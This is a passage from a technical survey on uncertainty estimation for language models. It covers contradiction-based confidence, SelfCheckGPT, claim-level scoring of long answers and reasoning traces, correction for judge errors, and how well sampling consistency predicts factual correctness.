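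### How many labelled pairs

The number of labels needed depends on what they are for. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition for PPI and reports no corrected result with fewer than 15. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work, but the intervals will be wide.

Estimating Se and Sp separately takes more labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that with Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.7 and a raw score of 0.3, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1. This is a favourable case because the corrected score is zero, so the lower half of the interval falls outside the possible range. By the same variance formula, a raw score of 0.5 would need nearly 900 labels.

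Sensitivity is especially hard to measure when contradictions are rare. If the true rate is 0.1, a random sample of 200 pairs contains only about 20 contradictions. A judge that detects 18 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 0.90, with a Wilson interval from 0.70 to 0.97. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels between the two classes to minimise the interval. For a judge with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95 that flags a fifth of the pairs, their rule gives non-contradictions nearly three times as many labels as contradictions.

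Checking whether error rates are the same for two models or prompts takes the most labels. Crayton estimates that it takes 292 negative cases per condition to detect a difference of ten percentage points in the false alarm rate when the rates are around 20 to 30 per cent. Crayton also tried to correct one comparison using error rates from 48 labelled responses per condition. The correction reduced the estimated effect from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The effect according to the reference labels was 7.0 points.

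For contradiction rates, the labelled pairs should come from as many different questions as possible. Twenty pairs from one question may contain only two distinct comparisons, so 200 pairs from ten questions could amount to a few dozen independent tests of the judge. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole questions, not single pairs.

### Why single claims need a different remedy

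Se and Sp are averages over many pairs. Over a large dataset, the judge makes mistakes at roughly the rates these averages imply, so subtracting the expected effect of those mistakes corrects the estimate. For one claim with two or three distinct answers, the averages are not enough to determine whether the judge made a particular mistake.

The correction can make the estimate worse, as it does in the Hawaii example. The judge flags 12 of 20 answers, so q̂ = 0.6 and the corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.65. The confidence moves from 0.4 to 0.35, away from the true value of 1.0. The formula raises a rate of 0.6 slightly because missed contradictions usually outnumber false alarms at that level, but here every flag was a false alarm.

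Correcting every claim with the same pair of error rates also leaves the claims in the same order, except for ties created by clipping. The correction therefore cannot improve the ranking or its AUROC.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found the same gap between averages and individual cases in another task, where language-model judges predicted how workers would rate AI responses. After recalibration, the judges' average scores were within 0.003 of the workers' average, but a constant fitted without any judge did about as well. For individual ratings, even the best judge explained less than 9 per cent of the variance. Using the judges with a small labelled sample to estimate the workers' average was not consistently better than using the labels alone.

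PPI doesn't help with a single claim unless people label some of that claim's own pairs, and with only a few distinct answers, they might as well label all the pairs. A few hundred hand labels and either correction can remove most of the bias from a dataset average. When the confidence in an individual claim matters, the same effort is better spent on judging that claim's most frequent answers correctly.

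## Long answers and reasoning traces

A question such as "Who is George Orwell?" calls for several paragraphs, and a single confidence score for all of them cannot show which statements are doubtful (*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, 2025). Zhang, Liu and colleagues observed in *LUQ* (2024) that similarity measures designed for short answers rate nearly all pairs of long texts as alike. Counting contradictions between whole texts can instead make nearly all pairs look contradictory. If a biography makes 25 claims and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of conflicting with another biography, the two texts conflict somewhere in 93 per cent of cases.

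For long answers, evaluators usually estimate a separate contradiction rate for each claim. To do this, they must split the response into claims and decide how to score samples that never mention a given claim. A model asked only for a person's birth year nearly always gives a year or refuses to answer, but it may leave the year out of a biography.

### Splitting a text into claims

Simple rules can split a text into sentences, and a language model can split it further into single claims. In the biographies and science texts that Bouchard and colleagues studied, a response contained about 25 claims, roughly five per sentence.

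A sampled text contradicts a sentence if it contradicts at least one of the sentence's claims. Suppose a sentence makes five claims, and 10 per cent of the sampled texts contradict each claim. The sentence's contradiction rate is 10 per cent if the same texts contradict all five claims, 41 per cent if the contradictions are independent, and 50 per cent if no text contradicts more than one claim. The sentence's rate doesn't show which case applies or which claim is in doubt.

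Truth is also harder to assess for whole sentences than for individual claims. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72 per cent of the claims were correct, but only 46 per cent of the sentences were. The non-contradiction score had a higher AUROC for claims than for sentences in nine of ten combinations of model and question set, and the same AUROC in the tenth. Less reliable reference labels for sentences may explain part of the difference in AUROC. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample, its chance-corrected agreement with the original grader was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences.

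Splitting a response into claims adds few errors. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model missed three claims. If a claim begins with "he" instead of a name, the judge has to guess who it is about.

Comparing 25 claims with 10 sampled texts takes 250 classifications. Each has a long text as its premise, though, which a classifier trained on sentence pairs may handle badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a variant that compares each sentence with every sentence of a sampled text and keeps the highest entailment score. Bouchard and colleagues applied the same matching to non-contradiction. Keeping the highest non-contradiction score means that a text counts against a sentence only if every sentence in the text conflicts with it. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.60,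 close to chance.

For contradiction, one should keep the highest score instead, because a single conflicting sentence is enough to establish a contradiction. This gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of sentence pairs, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 23 per cent of five-sentence texts. Matching claim against claim would also take about 6,250 comparisons per response, which Bouchard and colleagues considered too many to run.

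### SelfCheckGPT

Much of this approach comes from SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023). Its premise is that a model's sampled texts will agree on facts the model has learned and differ on details it has invented.

The test passages covered 238 people and other subjects, chosen at random from those with the longest articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia introductions. GPT-3 wrote one test passage about each subject using beam search, then 20 separate samples from the same prompt at temperature 1. The test passages contained 1,908 sentences. Human annotators rated 27 per cent of these as accurate, 33 per cent as having minor inaccuracies and 40 per cent as having major ones. Two people rated 201 of the sentences, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether a sentence was accurate was 0.75.

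The version closest to a contradiction rate uses a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The premise is a sampled passage Sⁿ and the hypothesis is a sentence rᵢ from the main passage. The classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each of the three relations. SelfCheckGPT uses only the logits for entailment (z_e) and contradiction (z_c):

P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)]

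The sentence's inconsistency score is the average over the N = 20 samples:

S_NLI(i) = (1/N) · Σ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

A score near 0 suggests that a sentence is accurate, and a score near 1 suggests that it is invented. The passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

Manakul and colleagues compared this with four other variants. One uses BERTScore, a measure of word similarity, to compare each sentence with the most similar sentence in each sample. Another generates multiple-choice questions from the passage and checks whether a separate system gives the same answers from the samples as from the passage. A third counts words across the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word. The last asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

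The measure of detection is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the method flags. A random score gets an area equal to the target class's share of all sentences. The passage column gives the correlation with human ratings.

| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Major errors in partly accurate passages | Accurate sentences | Passages |
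|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| Questions and answers | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| NLI classifier | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| Prompted model | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

The prompted model did best in every column. The classifier came close in most and needed much less computation, and both beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. The 0.925 for inaccurate sentences is less impressive given that a random score gets 0.730. The third column leaves out 32 entirely invented passages and counts only major errors as targets. The classifier's much lower score there suggests that it is better at recognising passages that are wholly made up than at finding the bad sentences in a mostly sound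 one.

When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the passage correlation rose from 0.741 to 0.788 for the classifier and from 0.783 to 0.859 for the prompted model. GPT-3's own samples therefore provided much of the information a reliable source would, at least for ranking passages about fairly well-documented subjects.

### Dropping the neutral class

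A sampled passage that never mentions a claim should be classified as neutral towards it. SelfCheckGPT's formula leaves out the neutral logit but still includes the passage in the average, so the passage's score depends on the small probabilities left for entailment and contradiction.

Suppose the classifier gives a passage that doesn't address the claim 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. Dropping the neutral class turns this into a contradiction probability of 0.01/0.03 = 0.33. Swapping the two small numbers would make it 0.67. A change of one percentage point in each, which may be noise, moves the score by a third of its range.

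Zhang and colleagues use the same normalisation because they expect neutral sentences to have little effect on how factual a response is. They average the entailment probability instead of the contradiction probability because a text can be irrelevant without contradicting anything. But this choice makes no difference, since the two probabilities add up to one once the neutral class is removed. Their method still correlated more strongly with factual accuracy than SelfCheckGPT did for all six models they tested on biographies, by 0.01 to 0.07. The improvement probably comes from scoring every sampled text against the others and averaging the results.

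### Scoring silence

*MetaFaith* adapted the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT because it works even when sampled responses contain different numbers of claims in a different order. For each claim and each of K = 20 responses, the judge's verdict becomes an inconsistency score x: 0 for supported, 0.5 for not applicable and 1 for unsupported. The confidence is

conf(a) = 1 − (1/K) · Σ xₖ

Suppose that 4 of 20 sampled biographies support a claim, 1 contradicts it and 15 don't mention it. The estimated confidence depends almost entirely on how one scores those 15.

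| Silent texts count as | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 − 1/20 | 0.95 |
| One half | 1 − (1 + 7.5)/20 | 0.575 |
| Nothing (left out) | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement | 4/20 | 0.20 |

Counting silent texts as agreement gives the contradiction-based confidence Ĉ, and counting them as disagreement gives the support rate. If the other five verdicts are clear, SelfCheckGPT's normalisation could give 0.70 when each silent text gets a contradiction probability of 0.33, or 0.45 when each gets 0.67.

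The scoring rule in *MetaFaith* gives a confidence of 0.575 only if the judge returns "not applicable" for texts that don't address the claim. If the judge takes the yes-or-no prompt literally, it answers "no" for these texts, as with refusals in short answers, and the confidence falls to 0.20.

If the question is how often another biography would contradict the claim, 0.95 is the right estimate. Estimating how often the model agrees with the claim when it brings the subject up requires leaving out the texts that don't mention it. That estimate uses only five texts, though, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.38 to 0.96.

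Counting silence as one half pulls the scores of rarely mentioned claims towards 0.5. If 19 of 20 texts never mention a claim, it gets 0.525 when the remaining text supports it and 0.475 when that text rejects it. The score also depends on length. If the model wrote longer biographies, more of them would mention the claim, and the score could change even if the model's knowledge had not. The support rate has the same weakness. It is therefore best to report both the share of texts that mention the claim and how much those texts agree.

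A sampled answer's silence on a claim gives some information about whether the claim is true. Entailment did better than non-contradiction for claims from long answers, and Bouchard and colleagues also found that the score without the neutral class had a higher AUROC than non-contradiction in all ten comparisons. Non-contradiction scores were also too high because they counted silence as agreement. For biographies by the Gemini and GPT models, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for non-contradiction, 0.10 to 0.18 without the neutral class, and 0.10 to 0.15 for entailment.

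*AGSC* (2026) tries to separate the reasons for a neutral verdict. It averages the classifier's three probabilities over all the sampled texts. If neutral has the highest average, it computes the gap between entailment and contradiction. A gap above a threshold suggests that the sentence mixes several facts, so the method splits it into single claims and scores each one. If the gap is smaller, the method treats the sentence as irrelevant and skips it.

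This rule can skip a sentence that the samples disagree about. If the averages are 0.50 for neutral and 0.25 each for entailment and contradiction, the gap between the last two is zero, and the sentence gets no score. But those averages could come from 20 texts of which five support the sentence and five contradict it, which is strong evidence of uncertainty. Checking whether both probabilities are small, instead of whether the gap between them is small, would better separate this case from one where the texts don't address the sentence.

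### Asking about each claim

One can avoid samples that don't mention a claim by turning the claim into a question and sampling short answers to it. Farquhar and colleagues used this approach to apply semantic entropy to long texts. *IUQ* (2026) also turns claims into questions, to test the model's knowledge separately from the text it has just written. It sometimes needs several questions per claim, because a claim can still contain more than one fact after the text is split.

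The approach did poorly in tests by Bouchard and colleagues, who asked one question per claim and drew six answers to it. The best AUROC for biographies was 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for checking whether other biographies entailed the claim. They attribute this partly to the questions. Asking for Katherine Ryan's profession, as in the earlier example, allows several right answers, and asking whether she was an actor reveals the answer. Questions written from whole sentences can work better, since a question about a sentence that lists all her professions has one complete answer.

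Writing the questions and sampling the answers also takes many more model calls. A response with 25 claims requires 175 calls, while sampling ten more biographies requires ten. Because the answers come from a new prompt, how often they contradict a claim may not match how often another biography would.

### From claims to a score for the whole text

The usual way to rate a whole response is to average its claims' scores. Bouchard and colleagues also tried using the lowest score, which reduced the correlation with the share of correct claims by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

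Sampling error is probably one reason the lowest claim score can understate the reliability of a long text. Suppose a text makes 25 claims, each with a true confidence of 0.9, and the evaluator draws ten samples. If the errors are independent across claims, at least one claim gets an estimated confidence of 0.7 or lower in 84 per cent of cases. The lowest score would then make a uniformly reliable text look doubtful. It can still help a person decide which claims to check first.

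### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps, called a trace, before they answer. A second trace for the same question may take different steps, or the same steps in another order, so most sampled traces would neither support nor contradict a given step. It is also often unclear where one step ends and the next begins.

Gani and colleagues deal with this by fixing everything that came before the step. They split each trace at its blank lines into steps s₁ to sₙ. To measure confidence in step sᵢ, they give the model the original prompt and steps s₁ to sᵢ₋₁, then draw ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. The confidence is the share of continuations that a judge finds consistent with the original step:

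C_S(sᵢ) = (number of consistent continuations) / 10

The results are averages over the tested steps, at most 20 per trace. This limit was checked by testing up to 100 steps in some traces and repeatedly picking 20 of them. The averages for a whole dataset barely changed. The limit matters more for a single trace, since testing 20 of 147 steps can easily miss the one where the model chose between two approaches.

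This estimate differs from the contradiction rate defined earlier in several ways. The continuations are sampled at temperature 0.8 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, so the estimate does not describe the model's unmodified distribution. Some steps, such as "Wait, let me check that", make no claim that a continuation could contradict. A continuation may also run for 200 tokens without reaching the original step's subject. Because the judge is prompted to assess consistency, it may well count such a continuation as agreement.

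### What a fixed prefix hides

Fixing the earlier steps starts every continuation from the same point. Agreement among the continuations then measures how reliably the model would take a similar next step from that point, but not how likely the model was to reach it.

Suppose a model is equally likely to start a problem with method A or method B, and the two lead to different answers. The trace under test starts with method A, and every later step follows almost automatically. The first step gets a confidence of 0.5 and the later ones get 1.0. With ten steps, the average is 0.95, although half of fresh traces would reach the other answer.

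Small doubts about individual steps can add up over a reasoning trace. If each of ten steps has a confidence of 0.9, the average is 0.9, but the chance of taking all ten as written is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The final answer may have a higher chance than that, because different steps can lead to the same answer. To measure confidence in the answer, one should sample whole traces from the original prompt and compare only their final answers.

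A reasoning trace can also be wrong even when resampling reveals no uncertainty. Gani and colleagues describe a story in which a logbook belongs in the passenger cabin, but Emily moves it to the cockpit. The model is asked where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote three steps and wrongly chose the cockpit. All the continuations at all three steps were consistent with the original, so its confidence was 1.0. A smaller DeepSeek model took 147 steps to reach the right answer, with a confidence of 0.54. One story is not enough to generalize about reasoning models, but it shows that a short misreading can be easier to reproduce than a long, careful argument.

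### When estimators disagree

Gani and colleagues compared this estimate with DeepConf, which uses token probabilities. At each position, DeepConf averages the negative log-probabilities of the five most probable tokens. The average is high when one token dominates, because the other four are then very improbable. The researchers divide the average by 8 and limit the result to the range 0 to 1. A position where all five tokens have probability 0.2 scores 0.20, while a position where one token has probability 0.99 and each of the other four has 0.0025 scores 0.60.

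They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how certain each step sounded and computed rank correlations between these ratings and the confidence estimates, averaged over models, datasets and prompts.

| Confidence estimate | Correlation with wording, per trace | Correlation with wording, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten continuations from a fixed prefix | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| DeepConf | 0.63 | 0.45 |

A third estimate, based on the model's hidden states, had a correlation of 0.21 per step.

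The estimates can differ widely on the same text. QwQ-32B correctly answered a legal question about whether a sentence overruled an earlier decision, but wrote in its trace that it was uncertain because it lacked details of the earlier case. The wording scored 0.57 for certainty, while the confidence estimates were 0.68 from DeepConf, 0.73 from the hidden states and 0.88 from the continuations.

DeepConf's stronger correlation doesn't make it the better measure of confidence in a claim, because it is computed from the same words that Gemini rated. A model that is about to write "maybe" or "wait" often has many plausible next words, which lowers DeepConf's score even if the model would reach the same conclusion when sampled again. Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about facts, as when a model could word the same birth year in several ways.

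Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the weak result for the continuations. Even if the true confidence had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of only 0.1 across steps, correcting for the noise of ten draws would raise the correlation per step only from 0.16 to about 0.28. Errors by the judge could explain more of the weakness. The judge was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers say performed about as well as Gemini. Manakul and colleagues found that some weaker models could not do a similar task at all, though those models were much older.

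Because the estimates disagree, a study's conclusion about whether a model's wording matches its confidence can depend on which estimate it uses. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single internal signal of uncertainty for their wording to reflect. The estimates could also disagree if such a signal exists and some of them measure it badly. Sampling a second set of ten continuations for the same steps would show how consistent the sampling estimate is, and hand-labelling a few hundred pairs of steps and continuations would show how often the judge is wrong.

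## Does the estimate predict whether a claim is true?

A model whose training data often includes the fact that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 will mostly repeat that year, while one that has to make up a date will vary its answers. True claims should therefore have higher contradiction-based confidence than false ones on average, and SelfCheckGPT's results on biographies fit this pattern. Confidence stops predicting truth when a model has learned a false claim, because it can repeat that claim as consistently as a true one.

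### Why consistency and truth are linked

Nakkiran and colleagues give a more precise reason to expect the link in base models. Suppose a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on one answer to each of many questions, but those answers are right only 60 per cent of the time. It could predict text better by shifting a little probability from that answer to the others on all these questions. Training should make such a simple improvement, leaving few gaps of this kind between probability and accuracy.

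The improvement is simple only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each possible answer. This is plausible for short answers, but less so when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters support this, since base models were well calibrated when they answered directly but not reliably so when they reasoned first. The researchers fully proved only that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. The other steps of the argument rest on weaker proofs and on these experiments.

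This mechanism makes a model's answers depend on its training text. If most web pages gave the same wrong year for the bridge, the best predictor of those pages would give that year too.

In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy channels that is very confident in a false claim. They argue that hedging this claim would misrepresent the model's state, since the model is confident even though the claim is false. They add that a model that can't distinguish its true answers from its false ones could be calibrated only by hedging all of them equally. In principle, though, it can always measure how much its own answers vary. In 2026, Yona and colleagues called the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

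Someone who asks a model when a bridge opened wants to know about the bridge, so whether the model would give the same answer again matters to them mainly as evidence about the date. Yona and colleagues establish what the estimate measures, but only tests against the facts can show how good this evidence is.

### Seven measures compared

Ilia and Aziz compared the contradiction-based measure with six others on 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. Two Llama models and two Qwen models answered each question by greedy decoding, and a person marked every answer correct or incorrect using a list of reference answers. The sampling-based measures used 10 answers sampled at temperature 1, and a DeBERTa classifier judged contradictions.

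The other measures were the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, the entropy over distinct strings, semantic entropy, the model's stated confidence, and P(True). P(True) is the probability the model gives to the option "true" when shown its own answer. The table gives the AUROC of the measures that ranked first, fourth and last in each setting.

| Questions | Model | First | Fourth | Last |
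|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 8B | Stated confidence, 0.92 | Semantic entropy, 0.76 | **Contradiction, 0.69** |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | Answer probability, 0.88 | Stated confidence, 0.79 | **Contradiction, 0.67** |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 7B | **Contradiction, 0.82** | Length-adjusted probability, 0.72 | String entropy, 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 0.5B | **Contradiction, 0.73** | Length-adjusted probability, 0.56 | P(True), 0.49 |
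| AmbigQA, unambiguous | Llama 8B | Stated confidence, 0.78 | P(True), 0.68 | String entropy, 0.58 |
| AmbigQA, unambiguous | Llama 3B | Length-adjusted probability, 0.79 | **Contradiction, 0.68** | String entropy, 0.59 |
| AmbigQA, unambiguous | Qwen 7B | P(True), 0.84 | Stated confidence, 0.70 | String entropy, 0.58 |
| AmbigQA, unambiguous | Qwen 0.5B | Length-adjusted probability, 0.66 | Answer probability, 0.61 | String entropy, 0.53 |
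| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Llama 8B | P(True), 0.79 | Semantic entropy, 0.68 | String entropy, 0.52 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Llama 3B | Stated confidence, 0.70 | Length-adjusted probability, 0.66 | String entropy, 0.55 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Qwen 7B | P(True), 0.68 | Length-adjusted probability, 0.65 | String entropy, 0.57 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Qwen 0.5B | **Contradiction, 0.71** | Length-adjusted probability, 0.60 | String entropy, 0.50 |

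The contradiction-based measure was the best of the seven in three settings and the worst in two. Stated confidence and P(True) were each best in three settings too, so none of the measures is a safe default.

Ilia and Aziz don't explain why the contradiction-based measure did so unevenly. Its rank depends heavily on how well the other measures did, since an AUROC of 0.69 put it last in one setting, 0.68 put it fourth in another and 0.71 put it first in a third. It came last on Llama 8B's trivia answers, where stated confidence did unusually well. Chance also affects the ranks. With 100 answers, 60 of them correct, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a new set of questions could easily reverse neighbouring ranks. But all three first places came with Qwen models and both last places with Llama models, which suggests that the best measure depends on the model.

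### When the correctness labels are wrong

Most studies of this kind use a program to label answers as correct or incorrect. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automatic labels. Only 14 of those 61 checked the labels against human judgments.

To see what label errors do, they relabelled their answers with several automatic methods, from exact matching to prompted language models. They called a method good, medium or bad according to how well its labels matched the human ones. Averaging their published figures over the settings gives these changes in AUROC:

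| Automatic labels | Measure that is truly best | Measure that is truly fourth | Measure that is truly worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Medium | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Bad | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

The best measures lose the most, and random label errors alone would produce part of this pattern. Suppose a fraction α of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a fraction β of those labelled wrong are really correct. If these errors are unrelated to confidence, then

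measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

With α = β = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.84, and one of 0.69 falls to 0.65. Random errors shrink the differences between measures but don't change their order.

The measures' ranking also changed in the experiments. On Qwen 7B's trivia answers, the contradiction-based measure ranked first under the human labels but about sixth, on average, under the medium and bad labels. String entropy rose from last place to nearly first under the bad labels, and its AUROC rose from 0.67 to about 0.96.

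Ilia and Aziz attribute such distortions to label errors related to confidence. When a grading program rejects correct answers, a confidence measure looks worse than it is if it rated those answers highly, and better than it is if it rated them poorly. Answer length probably causes some of these errors. Exact matching accepts "1932" but rejects "The bridge opened in 1932". Short answers are also more likely to recur word for word, which lowers string entropy. String entropy can then appear to predict correctness very well because it predicts the program's mistakes.

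Label errors matter most when a model makes few real mistakes. A correct answer that is marked wrong looks just like a confident error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a matching program counted 12 errors by Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions. A manual check found that three of these answers were correct and a fourth was to a disputed question, which left eight errors.

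Even automatic labels that closely match human labels can lead to a different ranking of the measures. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether the automatic labels give the same ranking as human labels, as well as whether they are accurate. In their experiments, a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell good labelling methods from bad ones.

### Errors that every sample repeats

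*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. It compared nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of fully repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The study sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes repetition more likely than unbiased sampling does.

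Semantic entropy separated wrong answers that varied across samples from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For wrong answers that the model repeated, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. The definition of semantic entropy almost guarantees the lower result, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of about zero whether it is right or wrong.

Contradiction-based confidence has the same blind spot. If a share s of a model's errors have an estimated confidence of 1.0, a correct answer can at best tie with them, and the AUROC counts a tie as one half. It follows that

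AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

In the three-sample study of trivia questions, four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers matched all three samples, so they received the highest possible confidence. This limits the AUROC to 0.78. More samples could raise that limit only if some of them contradicted at least one of those four answers.

People who use the measure need to know how often a claim is wrong when no sample contradicts it. Three recent studies allow an estimate, all of them with questions for which any different answer counts as a contradiction:

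- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options. The main data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers to each question from OpenAI models. A smaller test with 10 answers per question covered three Claude models.
- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) drew eight further answers to financial questions from small open models.
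- *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five answers to each of 77 questions from an official admission test for American law schools.

| Model | Questions | Agreement required | Wrong answers among those that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | At least 80% of 50 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | At least 80% of 10 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA | At least 80% of 10 | 36% |
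| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | At least 80% of 10 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | All 8 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finance | All 8 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | Law school test | All 5 | 3% |

The rates for finance and law can be calculated from other published figures. For example, Qwen3-8B gave unanimous answers to 82 per cent of the finance questions, and unanimous wrong answers to 19 per cent. These unanimous wrong answers were almost two thirds of its errors, so by the formula above, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.68.

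The figures for GPQA include answers that up to a fifth of the samples contradicted, so they are not quite what a user needs. Ding also warns that a few GPQA questions may have the wrong answer on record, and that some of the agreement reflects a bias towards certain positions in the list of options. When the options were shuffled, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in content on only 56 per cent of questions. Even when language models chose the same answer under eight different orders of the options in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), they were wrong 18 to 22 per cent of the time.

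More accurate models are not always easier to check by sampling. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its most common answer was right on 48 per cent of the GPQA questions, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. Opus 4.7's answers also agreed more than Sonnet 4.6's but were less accurate, though that comparison used only 48 questions.

Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but more uniform, so sampling is less likely to reveal the ones that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and drew eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were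 more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA, the probability of a match rose from 0.61 to 0.74.

A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They placed each question in a longer prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and examined the answers that became wrong. In 10 to 40 per cent of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The study excluded errors that come from firmly held false beliefs, so this figure does not cover the conspiracy example.

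These errors were partly systematic. For a Llama model on trivia questions, the errors with low semantic entropy under one longer prompt overlapped by 17 per cent with those under another, compared with 3 per cent for random subsets of the errors. Samples from the longer prompt would give the wrong answer high confidence, but samples from the plain question would contradict it. Comparing the two sets of samples could therefore expose this kind of error, while drawing more samples from the longer prompt would not.

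A second model can help catch falsehoods that the first has learned. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But models share some misconceptions. On 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as Ding estimated would happen by chance.

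### Sampling versus asking the model

Asking a model how sure it is takes one call at most, so if the aim is to predict truth, sampling has to do better to justify its cost. In the three-sample study, it did worse:

| Measure | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
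| Average of agreement and stated confidence | 0.973 | 0.926 |

The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few errors to detect. Averaging agreement and stated confidence helped for one model and hurt for the other, but neither change was statistically reliable.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports similar results. On mathematics questions, the confidence a model stated in one answer had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.705 for agreement between two answers. Averaging the confidence stated in eight answers raised the AUROC to 0.814. In a separate test with one OpenAI model, agreement predicted correctness much less well when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

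Other models are poor at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.554 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model gave the highest level of confidence for nearly every answer. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's answers correlated slightly more strongly with correctness than its stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), but both figures were very uncertain.

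Larger and newer models can be overconfident too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 72 per cent of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. It is therefore worth testing both stated confidence and sampling on a few hundred labelled answers from the model in question before paying for 20 samples per question.

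### From a ranking to a probability

A score can be calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a score that is always 0.6 for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A score can also be poorly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 1, as it would if every true claim scored 0.3 and every false one 0.2.

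An estimate used to reject doubtful answers mainly needs to rank correct answers above wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28 per cent, and the loss became negligible only at about 0.95.

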